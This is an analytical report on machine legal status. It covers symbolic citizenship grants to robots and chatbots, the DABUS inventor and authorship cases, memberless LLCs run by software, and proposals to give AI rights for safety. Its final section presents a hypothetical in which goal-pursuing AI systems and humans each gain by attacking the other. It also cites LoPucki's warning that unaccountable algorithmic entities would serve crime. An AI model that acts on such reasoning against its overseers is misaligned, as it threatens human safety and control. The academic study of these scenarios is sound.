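Paro is a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm people with dementia. In November 2010 the mayor of Nanto, the small Japanese city where a local company makes it, gave Paro a *koseki*, or family register, that named the inventor Takanori Shibata as its father. For humans, a koseki records births, marriages and deaths and proves that somebody is Japanese. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has pointed out the contrast between Paro and foreigners, who cannot have a koseki of their own however long they live in Japan.

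The family register entry did not change Paro's legal status. Japan's register law has no procedure for machines, and a register identifies particular people, whereas Paro is a product with thousands of copies. Shibata did not take on a parent's duties, and no Paro became his heir. US regulators had classed Paro as a medical device in 2009, a much better description of its legal position.

On 4 November 2017 the Tokyo ward of Shibuya issued a "special residence certificate" to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the character of a seven-year-old boy. People could talk to it through the messaging app LINE, and the ward hoped this would make local government feel more approachable. The certificate did not oblige the ward to find the chatbot a place in a primary school, as it must for a real seven-year-old who moves there.

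Japanese local governments had issued similar certificates for years. In 2003 the city of Niiza gave one to the cartoon robot Astro Boy, and a ward of Yokohama gave one to Tama-chan, a wild seal that had appeared in local rivers. Foreigners living in Japan protested the seal's certificate because they were excluded from the resident register, as they would be until 2012. Critics of Sophia's citizenship made a similar complaint.

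### Sophia and Saudi nationality law

A panel moderator announced the robot Sophia's Saudi citizenship during an onstage interview at an investment conference in Riyadh, calling it "a little announcement", and the Ministry of Culture and Information confirmed it in a statement, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017). DW asked the ministry what benefits the robot would get and received no reply. David Hanson, whose Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built Sophia, later said the news had surprised him.

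Sophia met hardly any of the conditions in Saudi Arabia's nationality law. According to Saudipedia's *Saudi Nationality Law*, a foreigner applying for citizenship must be an adult, have lived in the country for at least ten consecutive years, practise a profession the country needs, and speak, read and write Arabic. The application must include a residence permit and a passport. Sophia was based in Hong Kong and was 20 months old, since Hanson Robotics had first switched it on in February 2016.

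Under Article 29 of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia's *Saudi Arabian Nationality Regulations*, only the King may grant nationality to a person who does not meet the conditions. Under Article 25, decisions on nationality take effect when the official gazette publishes them. A conference moderator and a culture ministry therefore had no power to make anyone a citizen. The King could conceivably have signed a decree that the publicity did not mention, but that would have been an odd omission. Even a royal exception would raise a problem, because Article 29 lets the King waive the requirements for naturalisation for "a person", which presupposes that the candidate is already a person in law.

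Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship in a press release, but an older case shows that the state can change the law when it really wants to give papers to somebody the law has overlooked. Around 1960, Tahseen Baashen asked the authorities for an identity document for a foundling he had named Waleed. The 1954 citizenship law did not mention foundlings. An advisory council considered the request, the cabinet approved a new wording of Article 7, and the King issued a numbered decree that made children of unknown parents Saudi.

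People in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere quickly pointed out that Sophia had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, both of which the kingdom then required of women. Taken literally, the claim that Sophia had more rights than Saudi women was wrong, since there is no sign that the robot had any. It had no guardian because guardianship does not apply to objects. But the critics were right that the state had easily given a robot a title it withholds from people with a far better claim to it. Alsabeehg (2022), in *Report on Citizenship Law*, counts over 12 million non-Saudis among the country's 35 million inhabitants, mostly migrant workers, and finds that very few of them are eligible for naturalisation.

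The comparison is even more awkward for the children of Saudi women. A Saudi father passes on his citizenship automatically, but under the rules in force in 2017, the child of a Saudi mother and a foreign father had to be born in the kingdom, settle there permanently, speak fluent Arabic, show good conduct, and apply within a year of turning 18 to qualify. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia to allow mothers to pass citizenship on to their children* describes a later royal decree as a major change, although the conditions the article lists are close to those that had applied since 1985.

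The Saudi side was fairly open about the purpose. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot* called the grant "a symbolic display" for Neom, a planned business zone the government had announced at the same conference. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* reported that the ministry's press office was also promoting robotics as a big feature of the $500 billion project. Saudipedia still lists Saudi Arabia as the first nation to grant citizenship to robots, and many writers have called Sophia the first robot with legal personhood.

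### Who answers for Diella

Albania's case looks more serious because a head of state signed a document that mentions the machine, Diella. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The state's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

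The next day President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that made Rama prime minister. Under Article 2, as quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, "The Prime Minister shall also exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a ministry of artificial intelligence called Diella. AI World's translation refers to a "Virtual Minister" instead, but in both versions only Rama receives any power or duty.

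A separate decree then named 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them. The ministers swore an oath on their honour with a hand on the constitution. The Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions Diella only in describing Rama's responsibilities. The Denver Gazette reported that when journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's note *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing Diella as "formally named" a minister of state.

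On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video of Diella. The script included the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). This is a poor argument, because few constitutions mention chromosomes, and the reason is that their drafters assumed ministers would be people. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Article 100 of the Albanian constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The opposition erupted, and parliament approved the government within minutes and without a debate, which Tirana Times' *Albania's Fourth Rama Government Approved Without Debate* (2025) called unprecedented in 35 years of political pluralism. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used the avatar as "a second center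 of attention", so that the opposition argued about software instead of the government's programme.

Software can exercise a great deal of public power without being a person, just as a speed camera can start the process that leads to a fine. If Albania let Diella pick the winner of a road-building contract, a firm that lost unfairly would still sue the public body that awarded the contract, and any compensation would come out of the state budget. Whether Diella decides tenders is important for accountability, but deciding them would not show that it has rights. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist called it "just a chatbot".

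The only rights at stake in the later disputes belong to humans. DW reported that by February 2026 the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government, alleging that it had unlawfully used her face and voice for the avatar of Diella, the supposed minister.

Rama's promise about tenders has gone badly. In January 2026, Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. By Diella's first anniversary, investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that had developed it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). An investigation doesn't prove the allegations, and nothing suggests that the chatbot rigged anything, but Rama's "100%" left no room for a scandal of this kind. He was still promoting Diella at the United Nations that month. Zëri's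 *Rama* (2026) summarised its purpose as more accessible services and a more accountable state, which are much harder to score than the promise about tenders.

### Hanson's timeline to 2045

According to press accounts in May 2018, Sophia's maker, David Hanson, expected robots to match a one-year-old child by 2029 and an 18-year-old by 2035. He also expected a global civil rights movement for robots in 2038, and that androids would be able to marry, own land and vote by 2045.

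None of these dates has arrived. The 2045 forecast covers the rights to own land, marry and vote, which are not equally likely. Companies already own land, so a legislature could extend that right to machines without inventing much new law. But companies cannot marry, and voting would give machines power over the legislature. If Hanson meant that androids would have all three rights, the forecast is at most as likely as the least likely of them, which is probably the vote. He also makes and sells humanoid robots, and predicting that they will be citizens is good advertising for them.

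Hanson reportedly also expected lawmakers to resist, by trying to suppress the emotional development of machines so that people would feel safe. This part of the forecast has the most support so far, since four US states have legislated against AI personhood. However, they acted well before 2038, and they banned a legal status rather than a kind of machine.

### Stone's test applied

The table applies Stone's three conditions for holding a right, supposing that somebody destroys the machine or its software.

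| Machine | Who issued the status, and how | Can it sue? | Whose loss counts? | Who gets the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | Mayor of Nanto; family register entry | No | The owner's | The owner |
| Sophia | Saudi culture ministry; press statement | No sign that it can | Hanson Robotics' | Hanson Robotics |
| Shibuya Mirai | Shibuya ward; special residence certificate | No | The ward's or its suppliers' | The ward or its suppliers |
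| Diella | President of Albania; decree giving Rama responsibility | No | The state's | The state |

All four fail on every condition. They have no duties of their own either, so they fall short even of ships in maritime law.

### How to count them

A badly worded forecasting question can turn one of these announcements into a large scoring error. Suppose that in 2016 a platform had asked whether any country would grant citizenship to a robot by 2020, and a careful forecaster answered 2%. If a government's announcement is enough, the announcement about Sophia makes the answer yes, and the forecaster's Brier score is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, almost the worst possible. If the question requires a right that a court would enforce, the answer is no, and the same forecast scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004.

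Announcements should be counted separately from legal rights. There have been four announcements in about 15 years, or more if cartoon characters count, and none of them granted a legal right. Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting estimate of the chance that the next one will. After s successes in n attempts, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes in four attempts, this is 1/6, or about 17%. That is surely too high, because the rule doesn't account for why the attempts failed. A press office that wants a headline has every reason to pick a title that commits the government to nothing.

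The announcements show how much publicity a government can get by giving a machine a human title. Nanto was promoting a local product, Saudi Arabia a building project, Shibuya its chatbot and Rama his new government. The titles were easy to grant, and their value depended heavily on being first, which Saudi Arabia and Albania both stressed. A second robot citizen would get much less coverage, so the next government to try this will probably look for a title that nobody has used yet. A forecaster can be quite confident that another government will try, and should hardly change the probability of robot rights when that happens.

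If anything, the publicity may work against legal rights, as the complaint about press announcements in the 2018 open letter suggests.

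## Court cases over AI inventors and authors, 2018–2026

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, asked patent and copyright offices to recognize his AI systems as inventors and authors. Those titles have legal consequences, unlike the ones that governments gave Sophia and Diella for publicity. In October and November 2018 he applied for two British patents, one for a food or drink container and one for a light that attracts attention in an emergency. He later told the patent office that his AI system DABUS had invented both. He also tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author.

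Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, led the campaign and argued many of the cases. The applications eventually went to 18 patent authorities, so courts in several countries had to answer much the same question.

### What Thaler and Abbott asked for

Neither man asked any court to make a machine a person. Abbott (2019) explained in *The Artificial Inventor Project* that the applications listed the AI as inventor and its owner as the applicant and future owner of the patents. The campaign's website (The Artificial Inventor Project, *Patent*) states that DABUS is not a legal person and has no rights. Abbott's side pointed out that most inventors do not own their patents, because their employers do.

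The argument that Thaler owned the inventions relied on accession, the rule that whoever owns a thing also owns what it produces. A farmer who owns a cow owns its calf, and by the same reasoning Thaler, as the owner of DABUS, would own what it invents.

Their reasons for naming the machine were also about humans. In some countries, including the United States, lying about who invented something can be a crime. They thought taking credit for an AI's work would be unfair to real inventors, but not to the AI. They also predicted that patents on AI-generated inventions would lead to more inventive AI, and that without patents companies would keep such inventions secret.

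Even if Thaler had won every case, DABUS would therefore not have had a right in Stone's sense. If somebody copied the container, Thaler would sue, the court would assess his loss, and he would keep any damages.

The cases tested personhood anyway, because patent and copyright statutes give rights to inventors and authors. The British Patents Act grants a patent "primarily to the inventor" and gives the inventor a right to be named in it. In the United States, copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists. A judge who accepted a machine as an inventor or author had to explain who received those rights. If the machine held them, even briefly, it would be a legal person on the orthodox definition. If they went straight to somebody else, Thaler had to find a rule that sent them there.

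### The patent rulings

In July 2021, South Africa's patent office granted the first patent listing DABUS as inventor, with Thaler as owner. The office checks that the forms are in order but does not examine whether the invention deserves a patent (IP Stars, 2021). It accepted a machine's name on an official form, which had not happened with Sophia, but no judge had considered whether it should.

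About a week later, on 30 July 2021, Thaler won in the Federal Court of Australia, where Justice Beach ruled that nothing in the country's Patents Act excluded a non-human inventor. He added that such an inventor could neither apply for a patent nor receive one, so he avoided the question of personhood by separating the inventor's role from the inventor's rights. Davies Collison Cave's *Australian Appeal Court Denies AI Inventor Status* called the Federal Court the first and only court in the world to accept an AI inventor. The firm had acted for the patent office, which appealed.

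The victory lasted eight and a half months, until five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed it on 13 April in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They held that the right to a patent originates "in human endeavour", so the role of inventor could not be separated from that right. Two weeks later, the blog Patentology (2022) predicted that Australia's highest court would refuse to hear a further appeal. The court refused on 11 November 2022, as Bird & Bird's *AI patent ‘inventor’ hopes dashed by Australian High Court* reports. The forecast was not bold, since highest courts turn away most such requests, but few predictions about machine rights name a court and an event that anyone can check, as this one did.

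American judges had an easier text to interpret because the US Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". In *Thaler v. Vidal*, decided on 5 August 2022, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that this means human beings. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022), the court relied on the word's ordinary meaning, dictionaries and its own earlier cases, and found no sign that Congress had meant anything else. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 April 2023.

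The fullest reasoning came from Britain. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), decided on 20 December, five judges agreed on two grounds:

1. Only a human being can be an inventor under the 1977 Act, and DABUS is a machine, which the law does not treat as a person of any kind.
2. Owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to a patent. The Act lists everyone who can receive one, and each of them is either the inventor or someone whose claim comes from the inventor. With no inventor, there was nobody for Thaler to claim through.

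The second ground also defeated the argument that a machine's owner owns its inventions as a farmer owns a cow's calf. Lord Justice Arnold had already said in the Court of Appeal that no rule gives a machine's owner the inventions it produces. This seems right under existing law, because the doctrine of accession developed for physical things. Unlike a calf, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, and a legislature has to decide whether to stop them.

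One appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but thought that Thaler had met the requirement by honestly saying who he believed had made the inventions, and that it was not the patent office's job to check his statement. If Birss's view had prevailed, Thaler could have obtained patents without any change in the legal status of machines.

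The British result is harsher than the one in Kurzweil's dialogue, where Molly holds the patent on her assistant George's invention. Under the 1977 Act, if Molly admitted that George had invented it alone, nobody could hold the patent.

### Germany's compromise and other decisions

Germany's highest civil court gave Thaler much of what he wanted in 2024. It ruled that an inventor must be human, but that a human who merely causes an invention to be made can qualify. The German patent office then had to examine the application again.

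Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a stronger glue and it returns a formula that works. In Germany she can probably name herself as the inventor, because she started the process. American law requires an inventor to have had a definite idea of the complete, working invention, and she only described the result she wanted.

Accounts of the 2025 Swiss ruling differ. IP Stars reports that the court dismissed Thaler's appeal, while The Artificial Inventor Project counts the ruling as a success similar to Germany's. Both could be right if the court rejected DABUS but accepted Thaler as inventor.

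The same strategy failed elsewhere. When the European Patent Office's appeal board rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2021, it saw no reason why an AI's owner could not name himself. Thaler then filed an application naming himself, and the board upheld the refusal of that application in February 2026. In Britain, the Supreme Court had remarked that his first case might have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. He lost there too with applications that named him as the inventor, after years of insisting that he was not.

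Courts in New Zealand and South Korea ruled against Thaler in 2023, and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did so in January 2025. Saudi Arabia, which had announced a robot's citizenship, at first accepted his application naming a machine as the inventor of a drinks container but later permanently refused it.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Thaler never won a ruling over the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he applied to the Copyright Office in May 2019 and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The office refused to register it because no human had created it, and refused twice more when he asked it to reconsider.

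Thaler argued that the picture was a "work made for hire". Under this rule, an employer is legally the author of what an employee creates, which is how companies can be authors. This was the closest he came to asking for machine personhood, because it treated the Creativity Machine as his employee. The office's review board replied that he and the machine had no contract. Only a legal person can make a contract, so the machine could not have made one.

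In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, signed on 18 August 2023, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The appeal court agreed on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the appeal judges looked at what it assumes about authors: they can own property, sign documents, have a nationality and form intentions. Their copyright normally lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years, and a widow or widower may inherit some of their rights. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

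Some of these points would be weak alone. The court wrote that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author", but then conceded that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law barred them from owning copyrights. The ownership point also relies on machines having no legal capacity, so a statute that let AI systems own property would remove part of the court's argument. But the judges based their conclusion on all the provisions together, and those about an author's surviving spouse would still not fit a machine that could own property.

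The court rejected the work-for-hire argument because of one word in the Act, which provides that an employer is "considered" the author. The court read this as transferring rights that a human author has already created, so without a human author there are no rights to transfer.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on this, since he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. The decision leaves open how much a person must do to be the author of an AI-generated picture.

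The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. It made no comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Declining to hear a case is not a ruling that the lower court was right, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in another case.

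### Why a better machine would not have won

The British patent office accepted, for the purposes of the case, that DABUS had made both inventions by itself, and nobody investigated whether this was true. The UK Supreme Court decided the appeal on that assumption and still ruled against Thaler, so DABUS being too primitive was not the reason he lost.

The judges were interpreting statutes written decades earlier. In the copyright case, the D.C. Circuit quoted a national commission that in 1978 had called the computer "an inert instrument" able to do only what a human directs. The description fits AI in 2026 poorly, but the court used it as evidence of what Congress understood by "author" in 1976, which later progress in AI cannot change.

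Judges in all three countries left any change to legislators. In the first American patent ruling, in September 2021, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that AI might one day be sophisticated enough to count as an inventor in the accepted sense, and that Congress would then have to decide what to do. In the British Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing said, in a remark quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, that Parliament would have to amend the 1977 Act before anyone could patent a machine's inventions. The D.C. Circuit discussed Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and said Congress and the Copyright Office would have "time enough" to deal with such machines when they arrive.

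Legislators did not rush to change the law. After a consultation, the British government concluded that it had no evidence patent law was unsuitable for inventions made using AI, and worried that acting alone could be counterproductive. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office recommended against changing the law on AI-generated works.

Congress may not be entirely free to change it either. The Copyright Office argued that the US Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", requires a human author. The D.C. Circuit did not need to decide this. If the office is right, Congress could not make machines authors under that clause, so anyone who forecasts such a statute should allow for the possibility that judges would strike it down.

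### Crediting the human

Patent and copyright offices had to act before legislators did, because people were already using AI in their work. The offices still required a human inventor or author, and asked what that person had contributed.

The US Copyright Office issued guidance on AI in March 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), the office compares AI to a camera or a guitar pedal, which an artist may use freely, and asks how much creative control the human had over the result. In January 2025 the office added that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author. A person who creatively selects and arranges AI-generated images can still own the copyright in the arrangement.

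The office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kris Kashtanova wrote, and illustrated using the image generator Midjourney. It first registered the book, then withdrew protection from the images. Forrest observed that both this decision and the one in Thaler's case depended on the wording of a statute and did not address the legal status of AI.

Some people think the office is too strict. The Motion Picture Association complained that the office's broad definition of generative AI could cover ordinary film-making tools. The two sides disagree about how much credit humans should get, but neither proposes giving any to the machine.

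The latest American patent guidance on AI dates from November 2025. The patent office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia's (2026) account of an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody. The guidance does not bind courts, and as of November 2026 judges had not yet ruled on this approach. The firm advises that a researcher who gives an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer, and tells it to find genes that meet specific conditions, can say that the AI carried out a human's idea. A researcher who asks it to find every possible treatment in the data has a weaker claim, and should be able to show that a human did creative selection or testing afterwards.

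The law firm Nixon Peabody warned that one claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, including the parts that humans did invent. Lawyers also expect companies accused of infringement to argue more often that no human made the invention. If they are right, courts will often hear arguments that an AI system invented something, mostly from people trying to invalidate the patent.

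According to Singh, Sareen and Joshi in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, India and Europe, much like the United States, require the inventor to be human and allow people who contribute to an AI-assisted invention to claim it.

This solution also removes most of the practical pressure to recognize machines as inventors. If Mira can patent the glue by showing that she tested and improved it, she has no reason to spend years in court trying to get her software named as the inventor.

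### Abbott's predictions

Abbott's legal argument mostly failed, but one of his predictions about the consequences has some support. He said in 2022 that the Federal Circuit's ruling made AI-generated inventions unpatentable in the United States. This remains true of inventions that no human conceived, although treating AI as a tool probably keeps the number of such inventions small. His side had also warned that companies would keep such inventions secret if they couldn't patent them, and Nixon Peabody now advises clients to consider secrecy when an invention has no clear human inventor. It is hard to know how often companies follow this advice, because those that do don't disclose their inventions.

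The prediction that patents would encourage people to build inventive AI has held up less well. Developers have built far more capable systems since 2018 without this incentive. Patents might have encouraged them to build even more, but inventive AI has not been in short supply.

### Counting the results

The campaign's own list, last updated on 6 March 2026, gives the position in all 18 places.

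| Position in March 2026 | Places | Is an AI accepted as inventor? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent granted | South Africa | Yes, without examination of the invention |
| Success for Thaler with a human inventor | Germany, Switzerland | No |
| Refused, appeals pending | Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand, South Korea | No |
| Refused, no further appeal | Australia, European Patent Office, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, United Kingdom, United States | No |
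| Not yet decided | India, Singapore | Open |

The total is one acceptance and 15 refusals of an AI inventor, plus two applications without a decision. Two of the refusals, in Australia and Saudi Arabia, reversed earlier decisions.

Of the 23 judges in Australia, Britain and the United States who ruled on whether a machine could be an inventor or author, only Justice Beach said it could. This count excludes judges who only declined to hear an appeal.

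These are not 23 independent pieces of evidence, because the same claimant brought every case, made the same concessions, and asked about statutes with similar wording. The count is a very good guide to how the next judge will read a similar statute, but a much poorer guide to how a judge would handle a different kind of claim, such as Solum's imagined lawsuit in which an AI objects to being owned.

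### A machine as a party

Thaler's cases also differ from the lawsuit Solum imagined, in which the AI itself would sue. Thaler sued in his own name, so the judges never had to decide whether DABUS or the Creativity Machine had standing.

A case about a monkey suggests how American judges might approach that question. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an animal rights group sued on behalf of a macaque that had taken photographs of itself with a photographer's camera. The federal appeals court for the western states followed an older precedent in accepting that an animal could meet the Constitution's requirements for bringing a case, but held that the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue. An AI plaintiff would face the same objection under almost any existing statute, and might not even meet the constitutional requirements, since the precedent was about animals.

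### Did the courts move first?

Solum assumed in 1992 that judges and juries would be the first to face the question of AI's status. Forrest predicted in 2024 that judges would encounter parties "seeking to define the boundaries" of any status that sentient AI might have. Freitas made the most modest forecast in 1985, that courts would have to confront the assumption that authors are human, and it has come true.

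Courts ruled early on the narrower question of whether a machine can be an inventor. The British High Court rejected DABUS as an inventor in September 2020, before any US state had passed a law against AI personhood. But if the prediction that courts would move first means that they would change the law in a machine's favour, it has failed so far, because the only court to do so was overturned within nine months. On full personhood, some American legislatures have acted before a suitable case arrived, by telling judges not to recognise AI as a person.

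Forrest's prediction has no deadline and remains open. The most likely way for it to come true is through a constitutional claim like the one Solum imagined, because judges could not decide such a claim just by reading a statute and leaving the rest to legislators. They could still reject it, and 22 of the 23 judges in Thaler's cases ruled on the narrowest ground available.

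## Company law and limited legal status for AI agents, 2014–2026

Thaler needed officials to accept a machine's name on a form, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thought software could get many of the practical benefits of legal personhood without such approval, by running a company that already has them. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) begins with Bitcoin, a digital currency that a program can receive and spend without a bank account. A program that stores backup files could charge its customers in bitcoins and rent its own servers. A program could also operate vending machines by paying people to install and refill them.

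The program could not own the vending machines, though, or sue a supplier who failed to deliver. Bayern therefore turned to the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules.

### A company with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
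2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company. It says that the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the program needs and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The company is the legal person, and the program is still only property, but no human owner can now overrule the program or take the profits. If somebody breaks one of the vending machines, the company can sue for its loss, and the program decides how to spend the damages. Bayern calls this "a very close surrogate for legal personhood". It is less close if somebody deletes the program, because the law would treat the deletion as a company's loss of some software.

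### Would the company survive?

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can override this rule in the operating agreement, because the statute lists the rules an agreement cannot change and the 90-day rule is not among them. Bayern admitted in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. New York's statute allows 180 days, or any other period that the operating agreement provides.

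Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disagreed. By Bayern's account, Scherer pointed out that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and expected courts to reject a company run by software as absurd. Bayern replied that the same statute provides for periods when an LLC has no members, and that Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any. He added that dissolution only starts a winding-up period, which can last for years, and that the company can still sue during that time.

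Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but legislators wrote these provisions for ordinary situations, such as a family company whose last member has died, or one that a lawyer sets up in advance for a future client. The judges in Thaler's cases asked what a statute's drafters had assumed about inventors and authors. A judge who asked the same about an LLC's members could well conclude that the law allows an LLC to lack members temporarily but not permanently. German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915, and according to Bayern, Burri and colleagues in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), most accept them only for a transitional period.

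Bayern also offers two ways around the problem. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, as the statute requires, but no human members. In the second, the company has 1,000 human members scattered around the world, and any decision to interfere with the program needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 members to promise always to vote no, so a proposal to interfere can never get more than 980 votes.

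Bayern doubts that a challenge would reach court before the company had done a lot of business. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who runs the company. Bayern asks who has been wronged and whether the seller should get the house back. Those are good questions if the neighbours bring the challenge, but an unpaid creditor would have a much better claim and would probably ask the judge to find a human who could pay.

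Corporations may be harder to use than LLCs. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in favour of AI managers, says the law requires corporate managers to be natural persons. An Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted much of Bayern's legal argument and was alarmed by it. LoPucki doubted that an LLC could exist without members but thought the pair of companies that own each other would work. LoPucki also thought that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries.

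LoPucki defined an "algorithmic entity" as one in which a program makes the decisions without human participation and the entity's creator can no longer modify the program. LoPucki called such entities "inevitable" because they would react faster than human businesses, would not lose knowledge when staff left, and could not be held responsible in any meaningful way. LoPucki expected them to succeed first in crime and terrorism, where avoiding responsibility is most useful. For example, an algorithmic entity could match hired killers with customers and hide the fees behind layers of anonymous companies.

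The two also disagreed about whether legislators could stop this. Bayern had written in 2015 that they could "easily amend" the statutes. LoPucki replied that governments compete to sell company registrations, which brought in about a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose customers to one that did not, and the companies could still do business in both, because American states usually leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it registered. Bayern later moved closer to this view. Bayern (2019) wrote in a post for Oxford's law faculty that autonomous entities were "already out of the bag", and he said in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that they would be "very hard to prevent".

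One of LoPucki's forecasts has failed, at least in part. LoPucki wrote that making companies disclose their human owners was "not a presently viable reform", and cited an estimate that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required this disclosure, in January 2021. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, but LoPucki's account of how strongly the industry would resist disclosure explains that exemption rather well.

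### Wyoming, and what a working case would look like

Some legislatures have moved in Bayern's direction. Reyes (2021) reports that several states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses that run on computer code. Wyoming's 2021 law, the best known, lets an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO is a business whose members coordinate through programs on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that Bitcoin uses. As enacted, the law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed" only if its programs could be updated, and a DAO that took no action for a year would dissolve.

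Unlike LoPucki's algorithmic entity, which nobody can modify, a Wyoming DAO must be updatable, and it normally has members who vote. Registering a DAO therefore doesn't show that software can hold a company alone.

Bayern told his publisher in 2021 that such structures "already work today", meaning that the statutes allow them. The house and the vending machines are hypothetical, and in 2019 he wrote that some legal questions would have no answers "until we see the structures in practice". A convincing demonstration would need a company that earns and spends money under a program's control, with no human able to overrule the program, and a court that knows this and still treats the company as valid.

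The first part could happen without anyone noticing, because operating agreements are private and, as Bayern points out, a founder could give a false name for the member. We could therefore learn very little from a count of known cases about how many such companies exist. We could learn more about whether courts accept them, since judgments are usually public.

### Rights as a reason not to fight

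In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law, whereas Bayern asked what it already allows. To protect human safety, they want capable AI systems to have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

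Salib and Goldstein imagine AI systems that pursue goals of their own and are powerful enough to threaten humans. Under present law, the owner of such a system can switch it off or take anything it makes. They argue that this puts both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

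| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans keep the peace, the AI gets 5 by attacking and only 3 by keeping the peace. If the humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had kept the peace.

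Salib and Goldstein argue that promising to treat the AI well would not solve this. The AI would doubt that humans would keep the promise once it became burdensome, and a small shift in power could bring back the conflict.

Trade works better because it makes the other side worth keeping. Suppose that each year of peace also brings each side a gain of t from trade, and that after each year there is a probability d that trade continues for another. Peace is then worth

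3 + t/(1 − d)

to each side. If t is 0.5 and d is 0.9, this comes to 3 + 5 = 8, which is more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

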